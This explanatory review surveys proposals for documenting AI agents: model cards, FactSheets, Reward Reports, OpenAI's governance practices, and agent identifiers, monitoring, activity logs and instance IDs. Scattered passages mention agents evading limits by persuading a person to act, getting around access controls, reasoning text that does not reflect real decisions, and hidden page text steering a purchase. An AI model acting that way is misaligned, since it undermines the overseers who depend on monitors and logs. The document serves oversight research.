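# Documentation fields proposed for AI agents beyond the model card

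## What a model card records, and what it leaves out about an agent

A model card is a structured document that accompanies a trained machine learning model. It describes what the model is for, how well it performed in tests and for which groups of people, what data went into it, and the limitations known to its developers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed this one- to two-page format, which has since become the standard way to document models that other people can download.

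An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human direction. Current agents generally contain a trained model, so a model card describes part of the agent. The card does not cover the tools, the files and accounts the agent can access, or the decisions that take effect before a person reviews them. Since 2023, researchers and civil-society groups have proposed new documents to record these things. What these proposals add depends on what earlier documents already covered and whether anyone filled them in.

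### The nine sections

Commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the model card with this kind of failure in mind. Its core is therefore test results broken down by group, and much of the rest helps a reader interpret them. One of their two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

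| Section | What the card's author fills in | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended Use | Main uses, main users, uses that are out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; not for detecting emotion |
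| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance, and which of them the tests cover | Tests cover age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
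| Training Data | The same, where the developer can share it; otherwise a minimum, such as the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Many more false "smiling" verdicts on older men |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks and possible victims, mitigations, especially fraught uses | The faces belong to public figures; no new information inferred |
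| Caveats and Recommendations | Missing groups, further tests, the ideal test dataset | No data on race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

Two entries in a model card partly cover what a reader would want to know about an agent. The Factors section includes the "environment", but Mitchell and colleagues mean physical conditions, such as poor light or humid air, that make face detection less accurate. Their other example is a card for a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Its Intended Use section excludes fully automated moderation, which limits how much the model should do without a person. But this limit is not binding, and the card has no field for whether a given website follows it.

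Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

### What makes a system an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. They named four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

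- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions over a long horizon.

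A system is more agentic the more of these characteristics it has, especially in combination. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. This saves the user the work of choosing papers, but also takes away their control over the choice.

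Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are autonomous in this sense but are not agents on this account, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues also address the worry that calling software an "agent" relieves its makers of responsibility. They reply that whoever delegates a task can remain responsible for it, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. If that is right, a document about an agent ought to identify both its powers and who granted them.

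*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 67 agents, describes the usual design of an AI agent as a general-purpose model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model planning, memory and tools. In a typical cycle, the model produces text that works out the next step, the scaffold turns that text into a tool call, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A tool can be a search engine, a database, a program that runs code or a payment service. The agent's memory is partly in the model and partly in separate storage.

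The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Chan and colleagues quote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which defines it as "everything outside the agent". For a commercial product, that might be a sealed-off test machine (a sandbox), a user's own computer, a company database or the open web.

These parts change how harm occurs. Casper and colleagues compare a chatbot that writes malicious code, which does damage only if a person runs it, with an agent that can break into a website itself.

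### One model, two agents

A hypothetical company builds two agents on the same language model. One is a research assistant that can search the web, open documents in a shared folder and give its user a written summary, but cannot change or send anything. The other is a purchasing agent that checks stock levels, compares suppliers' websites, places orders and pays for them from the company's account without needing prior approval for payments.

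Both agents have the same model card because they contain the same model. The developer, version, architecture and training data are the same, as are the test results, since the developer tested the model rather than either agent. The only section with much room for a difference is Intended Use, where the developer might list procurement as a suitable task or warn against payments without supervision. Even then, the entry would record what the developer had in mind, not what the company had connected the model to.

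Suppose the model misreads a price on a supplier's page. The research assistant gives its user a wrong figure, which the user may or may not catch, while the purchasing agent pays the bill. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the two agents differ mainly in directness of impact. This difference comes entirely from the purchasing agent's payment tool and its lack of an approval step, both of which are outside the model.

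A developer could add a heading for tools to the model card, since Mitchell and colleagues never meant their nine sections to be exhaustive and invited developers to adapt them. That would help when one company makes both the model and the agent. It would help much less when a developer sells access to a model and thousands of deployers, the companies that run it for users, each attach tools the developer has never heard of. The main problem is that the card is attached to the model, and extra headings don't change that. Comparing the two agents properly requires a document about each agent as a whole. Casper and colleagues, who finalized a set of such "agent cards" in January 2025, wrote that agents had no framework equivalent to the model card at the time.

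### Documents that went beyond the model

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, proposed documenting more than the model slightly before Mitchell and colleagues first posted their model card paper. It covers AI services, which customers call over the internet. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may contain separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, none of which the customer sees. *FactSheets* also argues that a system of safe components may be unsafe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe ones. The same argument applies directly to agents, so documents for the individual components can't establish whether an agent is safe as a whole.

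A FactSheet covers a service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. It is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in industries such as telecommunications, in which a supplier states that its product meets a standard. The supplier usually runs the tests itself, and the declaration is often voluntary. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues wanted the metrics and test conditions standardized because a supplier who picks the tests can pick ones that favor its product.

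Our hypothetical company would have to write two FactSheets, one for each agent, which is already an improvement. But the example services in IBM's FactSheets paper take an input and return an output, such as a transcript, a fingerprint match, or a list of trending topics. The customer then decides what to do with that output, whereas the purchasing agent acts without waiting for someone to decide.

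Documents of this wider kind remained a minority. In *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 studies that proposed documentation checklists between 2018 and 2023. They classed 41% of the checklists as covering data, 37% models, 19% whole systems and 4% the use of AI-generated content. Developers were the intended readers in 61% of cases and end users in 11%. They classed FactSheets as "system cards", their term for any checklist that covers a whole system. AI developers use the same term for the long reports on risks, tests and safeguards that they publish with a new model or product.

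Standard-setters have also leaned towards components. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center, a civil-liberties group in Washington, asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to give clearer guidance on whole systems in a draft standard whose title mentions only datasets and models.

FactSheets widened the object of documentation. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with time. They wanted a document for systems that act, affect their surroundings and change after release, and they took its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. At each step $t$ the program observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number $r_t$, the reward. It learns a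 policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, that makes the total

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible. Here $H$ is how far ahead the program looks, and the discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A chatbot fits the scheme loosely: the conversation is the state, a reply is an action, and a user's thumbs-up can serve as reward.

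Gilbert and colleagues give several reasons why issuing a new model card with every update would fall short. The effects of a deployed system shift over time, and an update can undo earlier work to limit harm. Model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would change their minds. Customers also often use a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

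The paper sorts the changes by the kind of feedback that drives them. *Control* feedback is the system reacting to what it observes, as when a chatbot answers a message. *Behavior* feedback changes the policy itself, for example when the developer retrains the chatbot on users' ratings. *Exogenous* feedback is the world adjusting to the system, as when people search the web differently because chatbots exist. Designers can hardly specify exogenous feedback in advance, which is the main argument for a document they keep revising.

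A Reward Report has six sections: system details, optimization intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and system maintenance. The institutional interface section covers who has a stake in the system and whether users can contest its decisions. In the maintenance section, designers commit to a date for revisiting the report, name events that would require an earlier revision, and keep a changelog of what they changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between Reward Reports and other machine learning documentation.

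Gilbert and colleagues tried their documentation format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta had already published model cards for the underlying language model. Working with the chatbot's designers, they arrived at questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

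This document comes closest to what an agent needs among those from before 2023. Its implementation section has a field for the system's observations and actions, where the purchasing agent's payment tool could be recorded. However, none of its prompts covers whether a person must approve an action before it happens. The report is also organized around what a system optimizes, which fits poorly when a company has assembled an agent from somebody else's finished model and a handful of tools, because the company may have no reward function to report.

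### What happens to documentation in practice

All of these are proposals, and a field is useful only if people fill it in. The largest body of evidence on whether they do comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined every model repository there as of October 2022 and used keyword searches to detect which sections each model card contained. Of the 74,970 repositories, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

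| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly describe how they made the model. They are much less likely to describe how it performs or where it fails, although Mitchell and colleagues invented the card to break down performance. Keyword detection only shows that a section exists, so the share of cards with a *useful* limitations section is presumably even lower. Sections on training and environmental impact became more common over time, while the other sections became rarer. Few cards have an environmental section, and about 85% of those sections came word for word from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. Software could probably fill in some agent fields the same way, such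 as a list of connected tools, but probably not a description of who can stop the agent.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a card makes a difference. They picked 42 popular models with no card or a very thin one, and a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, at about 40 minutes each. A control group of 92 similar models stayed as it was. The authors compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with the equation

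$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 (T \times P)$$

where $Y$ is a model's downloads relative to its own earlier average, $T$ is 1 for models that received a card, and $P$ is 1 for the weeks afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the extra change in the treated group, over and above whatever happened to everyone.

The cards went up in two batches, a week apart, with different results. In the later batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change among the controls. In the earlier batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls, so there was no apparent effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, inside the three-week window of both batches. A card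 may raise downloads, but 42 models are too few to tell. Downloads measure popularity in any case, and a good card might put some users off.

There is less evidence on whether documentation leads to better decisions. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology. They describe the evidence directly linking documentation to better governance as "limited". Only eight of the 37 frameworks had any empirical evidence for their design or use. Most authors had checked their template by filling it in themselves, which gives little evidence of how well a hurried engineer could use it. In the version for researchers, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen raised the count of studies to 22 and explained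 that they had chosen publications for relevance, without fixed inclusion rules, so other reviewers might have reached somewhat different conclusions.

Winecoff and Bogen found four ways documentation is supposed to help: it could inform a system's users, get different teams talking, prompt developers to think about ethics, and encourage better engineering generally. The evidence for these is mixed. In one study of 23 practitioners, those who received documentation with a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. Those without it often recognized the problems once the researcher pressed them, and both groups struggled to plan what to do. In another study, a significant proportion of non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

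Poor documents mostly have mundane causes. Employers rarely reward the work, and the writers often don't benefit from the documents themselves. Some writers copy text from an earlier project or leave questions blank. Others omit ethical concerns because the document could cause legal or public-relations problems if outsiders saw it. That last motive seems likely to strongly affect how agents are documented, since a candid entry for the purchasing agent would state that the company lets software spend its money unsupervised.

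Documentation may also matter more for agents than for most models. Winecoff and Bogen observe that many practitioners skim a document and then ask the developers, which works inside one company. A deployer that builds on another company's model usually cannot do this and has to rely on what the developer wrote down. Winecoff and Bogen also point out that a field with a fixed set of answers can automatically trigger a next step, such as a review before launch. A yes-or-no field for "can make payments without approval" could easily trigger such a review, though a rule like this could miss anything nobody thought to list.

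## Agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs, 2023–2024

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on keeping agents safe and deciding who is accountable for the harm they cause. In one example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties can blame one another, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made purchases themselves, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they think agreed baseline practices would help show who fell short.

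"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, suggests seven practices: testing whether the agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity legible to the user, monitoring it automatically, making its actions attributable to somebody, and keeping it interruptible. It contains no documentation template, but five of the practices depend on someone keeping a written record.

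### What OpenAI's practices would require someone to write down

A deployer that limits an agent's actions might forbid some outright, require approval for others (such as a large irreversible payment), and make the agent time out until a person reauthorizes it. Someone has to record which actions fall into each group. Unlike a model card's out-of-scope uses, this list would show what the software actually prevents. Even a complete list would not cover indirect routes to a forbidden action. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent barred from an action could send a permitted email persuading a person to take it instead. They also worry that users who face many approval requests will approve them without careful review, so an approval requirement may be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

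To make an agent's activity legible, Shavit and colleagues suggest a ledger of actions that the user can inspect. A ledger slows the agent down less than asking the user for approval, so it can cover more actions. But the user sees these actions only afterwards, so they should be easier to reverse. A deployer could also show the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before acting. Shavit and colleagues warn that models sometimes don't rely on this text when deciding, and that it can become too long to read.

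Automatic monitoring partly addresses the problem of long agent logs by having another AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it may double the computation required, and a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may hijack the monitor too. Naming the monitoring model in an agent's documentation would therefore be useful.

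Each running copy of an agent, or instance, could carry a unique identifier linked to information about its user, much like a business registration, to make its actions attributable. Shavit and colleagues would keep this optional in many settings and allow anonymity, but a bank could require an identifier before a transaction.

Interruptibility means that the user can always stop the agent and any sub-agents it has started, or withdraw a single power such as access to a credit card. An agent stopped halfway may leave a task unfinished, for example after sending two of five meeting invitations. Shavit and colleagues suggest preparing a fallback in advance, such as a script that notifies the two people already invited. The documentation would cover who can stop the agent and what happens to unfinished work. When a user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the data center operator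 might have to, which requires knowing roughly which agents they are running.

### Why visibility needs its own measures

Shavit and colleagues treat identifiers, monitoring and records as separate practices with many open questions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, brought them together as three ways to obtain "visibility", by which they mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. (Alan Chan also led the 2023 paper that set out four properties of agentic systems.)

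Tests before release can't provide this information, because users and deployers add tools and instructions afterwards. Some harms also take years to appear. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires a company's staff over a long period. A bias in its choices might become obvious only when someone compares many companies that use such agents.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses law and economics to argue for visibility into AI agents. People who delegate work usually know less about it than whoever does it, and they compensate with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt thinks incentives and penalties work poorly on software that doesn't inherently value money or freedom, and that human monitors can't match an agent's speed and scale. Visibility would help people notice problems, intervene, and check whether a governance measure works. Developers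 can also make AI agents record their own activities automatically, which is an advantage over human agents.

Kolt sees two obstacles. Researchers still understand little about how the underlying models work, and people outside the leading companies have limited information about these systems. Activity logs do little to explain how the models work, and they help outsiders only if outsiders can access them. Kolt co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, so his endorsement of the three measures is not independent support.

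### Agent identifiers

A deployer attaches an agent identifier to some of an agent's outputs so that others know an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. The closest existing technique is the watermark, a mark embedded in an image, text or audio file to show that AI produced it. An identifier for an image might take the form of a watermark, but identifiers can also cover tool calls and service requests. For example, when the purchasing agent from the previous section places an order, it sends a shop's software a request that contains no picture or prose to mark. The identifier can instead go in the header of the web request, which carries information about the request itself.

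How intrusive an identifier is depends on which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. At the mild end, a deployer might mark only large purchases, using a mark that only the shop can see and that shows only that an agent placed the order. The shop could then count agent orders or check them more carefully, but couldn't tell which orders came from the same agent. At the other end, every output might carry identifiers for the instance and its user, visible to the bank, the other party and any other agents involved. That would make it much easier to trace a bad order, and also to track the user.

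Chan and colleagues called the further information that a deployer could attach to an identifier an "agent card". They listed possible contents in an appendix:

| Subject | Proposed fields | Nearest model-card field |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying system | Tests of how agentic and how general it is; past incidents and worrying test results; other systems it depends on | Model Details and Quantitative Analyses, in part |
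| Particular instance | Who or what started it; its goal, both as the user stated it and as the agent appears to pursue it; tools; permissions; lifetime; sector; how many people it can affect and how severely; how easily people can oversee it | Intended Use for the sector; nothing for most of the rest |
| Parties involved | User, developers, compute provider, tool providers, people the agent has dealt with | Model Details for the model's developer |

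The fields about the instance are the most novel. They are also hard to fill in by hand, because they can change every time someone starts the agent. A developer could write the entries on the underlying system once, but software would probably have to generate the lists of tools and permissions for each run. Other entries need human judgment, especially the goal the agent appears to pursue.

A regulator that received reports of an agent running financial scams could match the identifier on the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. In a blog post also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan describes a more routine case in which the deployer sends a bank the agent's unique ID with a payment, and perhaps also states whether the agent meets certain security standards. Because the card might identify the user, Chan and colleagues suggest that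 riskier activities should have more detailed cards.

### Real-time monitoring

Monitoring means checking an agent's behavior as it happens, usually with software, and flagging or blocking anything that breaks a rule. The deployer can check all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider, such as a bank or a flight-booking site, can check only its own exchanges with the agent.

Monitoring doesn't require logging. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring without logs to a messaging app whose filter deletes abusive messages without storing the conversation. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with automated abuse checks but no logging. Google's no-logging option, however, still kept logs for 72 hours.

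Because the monitor must check actions immediately, it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a block on sending out sensitive data. It could also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence by, for example, making large transactions or running many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the agent and check that the user approves before letting it continue, as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The monitor would probably miss an ordinary payment based on a misread price, because the payment breaks no rule.

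A more intrusive form of monitoring combines data from many agents. Two sellers' agents may each set prices that look normal, and only a comparison would reveal that the prices move together, which might indicate collusion. Detecting this requires watching many users' agents at once, and identifiers would show which agents had dealt with each other.

Only the deployer and tool providers need to see the raw activity, although a deployer might report flagged behavior to the authorities. A document for outsiders could still list the monitoring rules, the thresholds and what happens after a flag. Chan and colleagues also suggest letting users request human review when a monitor blocks their agent, and the document could include a field for this.

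### Activity logs, and what they would show about one purchase

An activity log is a stored record of some of an agent's inputs and outputs. Deployers would log the whole agent's activity, and tool providers would log the use of their own services. Chan and colleagues suggest separate logs for tool use, reasoning, memory and so on, since different people need different parts. The logs could range in detail from summaries or samples to a record of everything the agent did.

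The purchasing agent shows how much the level of detail matters. Suppose it finds that the company is 400 boxes of paper short. One supplier charges $38 per box. Another charges $4.20 per ream, or $42 per box of ten. The agent mistakes $4.20 for the price of a box and orders from the second supplier, expecting to pay $1,680. The company pays $16,800, which is $1,600 more than the first supplier would have charged.

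| Step | Minimal log | What a detailed log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the stock database | Time, tool, success | The query and the answer: 400 boxes short |
| Opens the two suppliers' pages | Time, tool, success | The text of both pages, with prices and units |
| Chooses a supplier | Nothing, since the agent calls no tool | Reasoning that treats $4.20 as the price of a box |
| Places the order | Time, tool, permission used, success | Supplier, quantity, order confirmation |
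| Pays | Time, tool, permission used, success | Amount, account, receipt |

Engineers use minimal logs of roughly this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a template for logging calls between agents, with fields for the time, both agents' identities, the skill used, the permissions and the outcome, but not for the content exchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to keep more detailed logs, covering inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected.

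With the minimal log, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events and see that the agent paid once, with a valid permission, and that no tool failed. The bank can supply the amount from its records. But the investigator can't tell why the agent chose the more expensive supplier. The agent might have misread the price, the supplier might have raised the price after the agent read the page, or the page might have contained hidden text telling the agent to buy there. The investigator can tell these explanations apart with the detailed log, because it contains the page as the agent received it. The stored page and order are also better evidence than the model's stated reasoning, which Shavit and colleagues warn may not be what drove its decision.

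Even a very detailed log can omit who had the right to allow an agent's purchase. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorized the recipient or which company policy permitted it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends a single chain that links the user's request, the data, the reasoning, the tool calls, any human approval and the final action. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says investigators also need the identity behind each tool call to help them distinguish badly managed permissions from an agent that got around its access controls. If an agent paid for a purchase with an employee's login, the bank's records alone might point to the employee.

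Investigators also need logs to be kept after an agent finishes and protected from alteration. Chan and colleagues note that harm can appear after an agent has finished, and that a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory, so an investigator may have to combine several logs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change them, would be safer.

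### Agents that users run themselves

So far, all three measures have relied on a deployer that sees everything the agent does. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to handle a large share of agent activity, because at the time only deployers offered the most capable models. But a user can download a model and run an agent without a deployer. The user then decides whether to attach an identifier, run a monitor or keep a log, and someone planning a fraud will presumably do none of these.

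In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out that when a downloadable model runs on rented cloud servers, a host still processes the usage data. If thousands of people run it on their own machines, the hosts are small and scattered, so collecting data at scale becomes difficult.

Chan and colleagues also consider two other kinds of company, one of which is compute providers, which rent out hardware. These providers can notice a very large deployment from the resources it uses. They could then find out whether it runs agents and ask the customer to prove that it has visibility measures. This might catch someone running a huge number of agents, but a single purchasing agent would use far too little computing power to be noticed.

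Tool providers can influence even smaller users who run their own agents, because those agents still need a bank to make payments. The bank could refuse requests from agents that lack a trusted identifier. An agent could get around this by using the bank's ordinary website and passing as a human. Chan and colleagues suggest better detection of disguised agents and identity checks for risky actions, but admit that agents might forge or steal identity documents. They also hope that most users will prefer interfaces built for software, which are easier for agents to use.

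The hope that agents would use a separate interface from people looks weaker after January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. Kolt describes it as an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a person does. Using the human interface had become an ordinary product feature rather than a way to evade checks. OpenAI could still see what Operator did, but a website couldn't rely on a separate interface to tell agents from people. Later schemes for signing web requests are meant to let an agent prove its origin to an ordinary website.

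### Privacy and concentration of power

A record of an agent that does someone's shopping, banking and correspondence is in effect a record of that person. Chan and colleagues accept this objection to monitoring and add that watching agents may be easier than watching people, because so much activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or companies could abuse that position. Shavit and colleagues also worry that people who know someone is monitoring their agent may censor themselves, even if the monitoring is meant to help them.

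Chan and colleagues' main reply is to collect less when the risk is low and to restrict who can see the data that is collected. They divide access by *granularity*, the amount of detail, and *quantity*, the number of records. A researcher might get only statistics, individual records with the names removed, or records that identify users. Someone might see all the records, those that match an approved search, or specific ones requested for a compelling reason. Each party should get the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose, and an independent adjudicator could approve requests about a particular user. They also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

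These access rules are sensible, but storing the data is still risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. The detailed log of the paper purchase would include the company's account details, and an agent handling someone's medical appointments would leave a much more sensitive log. Researchers have still not resolved this problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same conflict between tracing errors and surveillance, and again recommends role-based access and limits on retention.

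One objection is that enforcement could concentrate power. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, users will feel pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that log too much or don't support the user's language. Certification could also protect large companies from competition, and a failure at one of them would affect more people. Compute providers are so few that, in Chan and colleagues' view, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

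Chan and colleagues reply that visibility standards could start as voluntary, so that people learn where the standards help before they become law. Tool providers could require identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and regulators could cover businesses above a certain size and exempt personal use. Courts could consider compliance when deciding liability, so that users without an identifier would face more legal risk but keep their access. They also suggest that open-source software could let anyone add an identifier to their own agent, with an independent body to certify it. They model this on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

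The last proposal would do the most to keep the market open, but it conflicts with accountability. A free certificate that anyone can get automatically may show that an agent is involved without showing who is responsible for it. If the certifier checks users' identities, it becomes another gatekeeper with sensitive data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards may not reveal malicious use. Requiring identifiers only for a few dangerous services seems the most defensible option, since it would reduce privacy for fewer people and the potential harm is larger. Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption of any of the three measures, and ask for more research on their effects first.

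### Documenting a log without publishing it

Much of the privacy objection concerns the contents of logs, which a public document about an agent doesn't need to include. The document can describe what the deployer logs, how long it keeps the records, who can read them and how it protects them from tampering. For the purchasing agent, an entry might list what the company stores (every tool call with its parameters and the text of every page the agent reads), how long it keeps the records (a year) and who has access (the finance manager and the auditors), without disclosing any supplier, price or account number.

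A reader can still learn a lot from such an entry. If a company deletes its logs after 72 hours, nobody can use them to investigate a payment that an auditor questions the following month. If the company logs only the names of tools, investigators can only guess whether the agent misread the price. A model card has no equivalent entry, because an activity log exists only once the agent is running.

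*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar split for investigations. Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the system's tools. Developers and deployers can attach this material to an incident report, or keep it and provide it on request. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments also collect aggregate figures, such as how much AI applications use tools, which would give the public some idea of what agents do without disclosing individual logs.

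Like a model card, a statement about logging needs outside checks, which should confirm that the logs exist and match the description. The statement should also include a way for outsiders to request entries that concern them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found several systems that gave developers detailed traces but gave no equivalent record to the person whose work, account or transaction the agent had changed. In the paper purchase, the supplier might need the order entry to contest a refund, but it can't see the company's log unless someone has granted it access in advance.

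## Identifying a single running agent, 2024–2026

A supplier that wants to see the log entries about its own order has to say which agent it dealt with. If the buyer runs twenty copies of its purchasing agent, the agent's name doesn't identify the copy, and the name of the underlying model is even less specific. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) builds on the agent identifiers that Chan and others had proposed as a visibility measure, and describes what an ID for one running copy would contain.

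They compare such an ID to an aircraft's tail number. An airline or a regulator can use a tail number to look up one aircraft's maintenance and incident history and judge whether that aircraft is safe, whereas the name "Boeing 747" leads only to facts about the design. A model name works like "Boeing 747", and a model card describes the type, so the card can't record that an attacker hijacked one copy of an agent yesterday, or that one user gave it unusual instructions.

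More exact technical labels also fail to identify a single running agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes version tags and hashes of a model's weights (short fingerprints computed from its parameters) as "partial identifiers" because agents from the same release share them.

### What counts as one instance

An ID scheme for AI agents needs a rule for what counts as one agent, because people can copy, merge and reload software, whereas an aircraft remains one object for decades. Chan and colleagues define an instance as a user plus a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. They chose this definition because earlier events in a session can affect what the agent does next, while events in another user's session normally can't, unless the two sessions interact or share something such as a bank account.

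This definition leaves out memory, as the paper notes in a footnote, which matters for agents that save notes between sessions. Suppose the purchasing agent saved its misreading of the price of paper as a note. A new session the next morning would load the note and repeat the mistake, but it would count as a new instance with no recorded errors. An appendix gives a more general definition that covers copies and mergers but has no explicit rule for saved notes. The paper does list external memory among the things an ID could describe.

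The proposed identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest how a deployer might assign it in the less obvious cases:

- **Reloading:** a saved session keeps its old ID when the user reopens it.
- **Branching:** if a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the original.
- **Combining:** an agent made out of several others gets a new ID that links to theirs, since the originals can keep running.
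- **Fine-tuning:** further training can change behavior, so the system part of the identifier changes and links to the old one.

Links between IDs matter more than exactly how the deployer defines a new instance. If a copied session's ID links to its ancestor, an investigator can find the earlier history whether or not the copy counts as a new instance.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, instead counts agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Its opening example is an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself, which might count as one agent or seventeen. According to the paper, people would have to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its behavior. This method may be right for a court, but a deployer's software can't easily apply it every time someone opens a session. Counting sessions is cruder but much easier to automate.

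### What an ID contains and who can read it

An ID consists of an identifier and attributes, the paper's term for any information that could help someone dealing with the instance. Attributes can describe behavior (past incidents), properties (a system card or test results), context (the deployer's standing instructions, external memory) and relationships (which agents created this one, and which it has created). They can also be more or less specific. An incident record might cover one instance, all of one user's instances, or every incident involving hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4.

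For a first version, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances. Only the IDs are specific to the instance. Chan and colleagues would add an instance's own incident history if agents come to run for long periods. A deployer could fill in most of the list automatically, and it is much shorter than the list proposed for agent cards in the earlier visibility paper, which included goals, permissions and tools.

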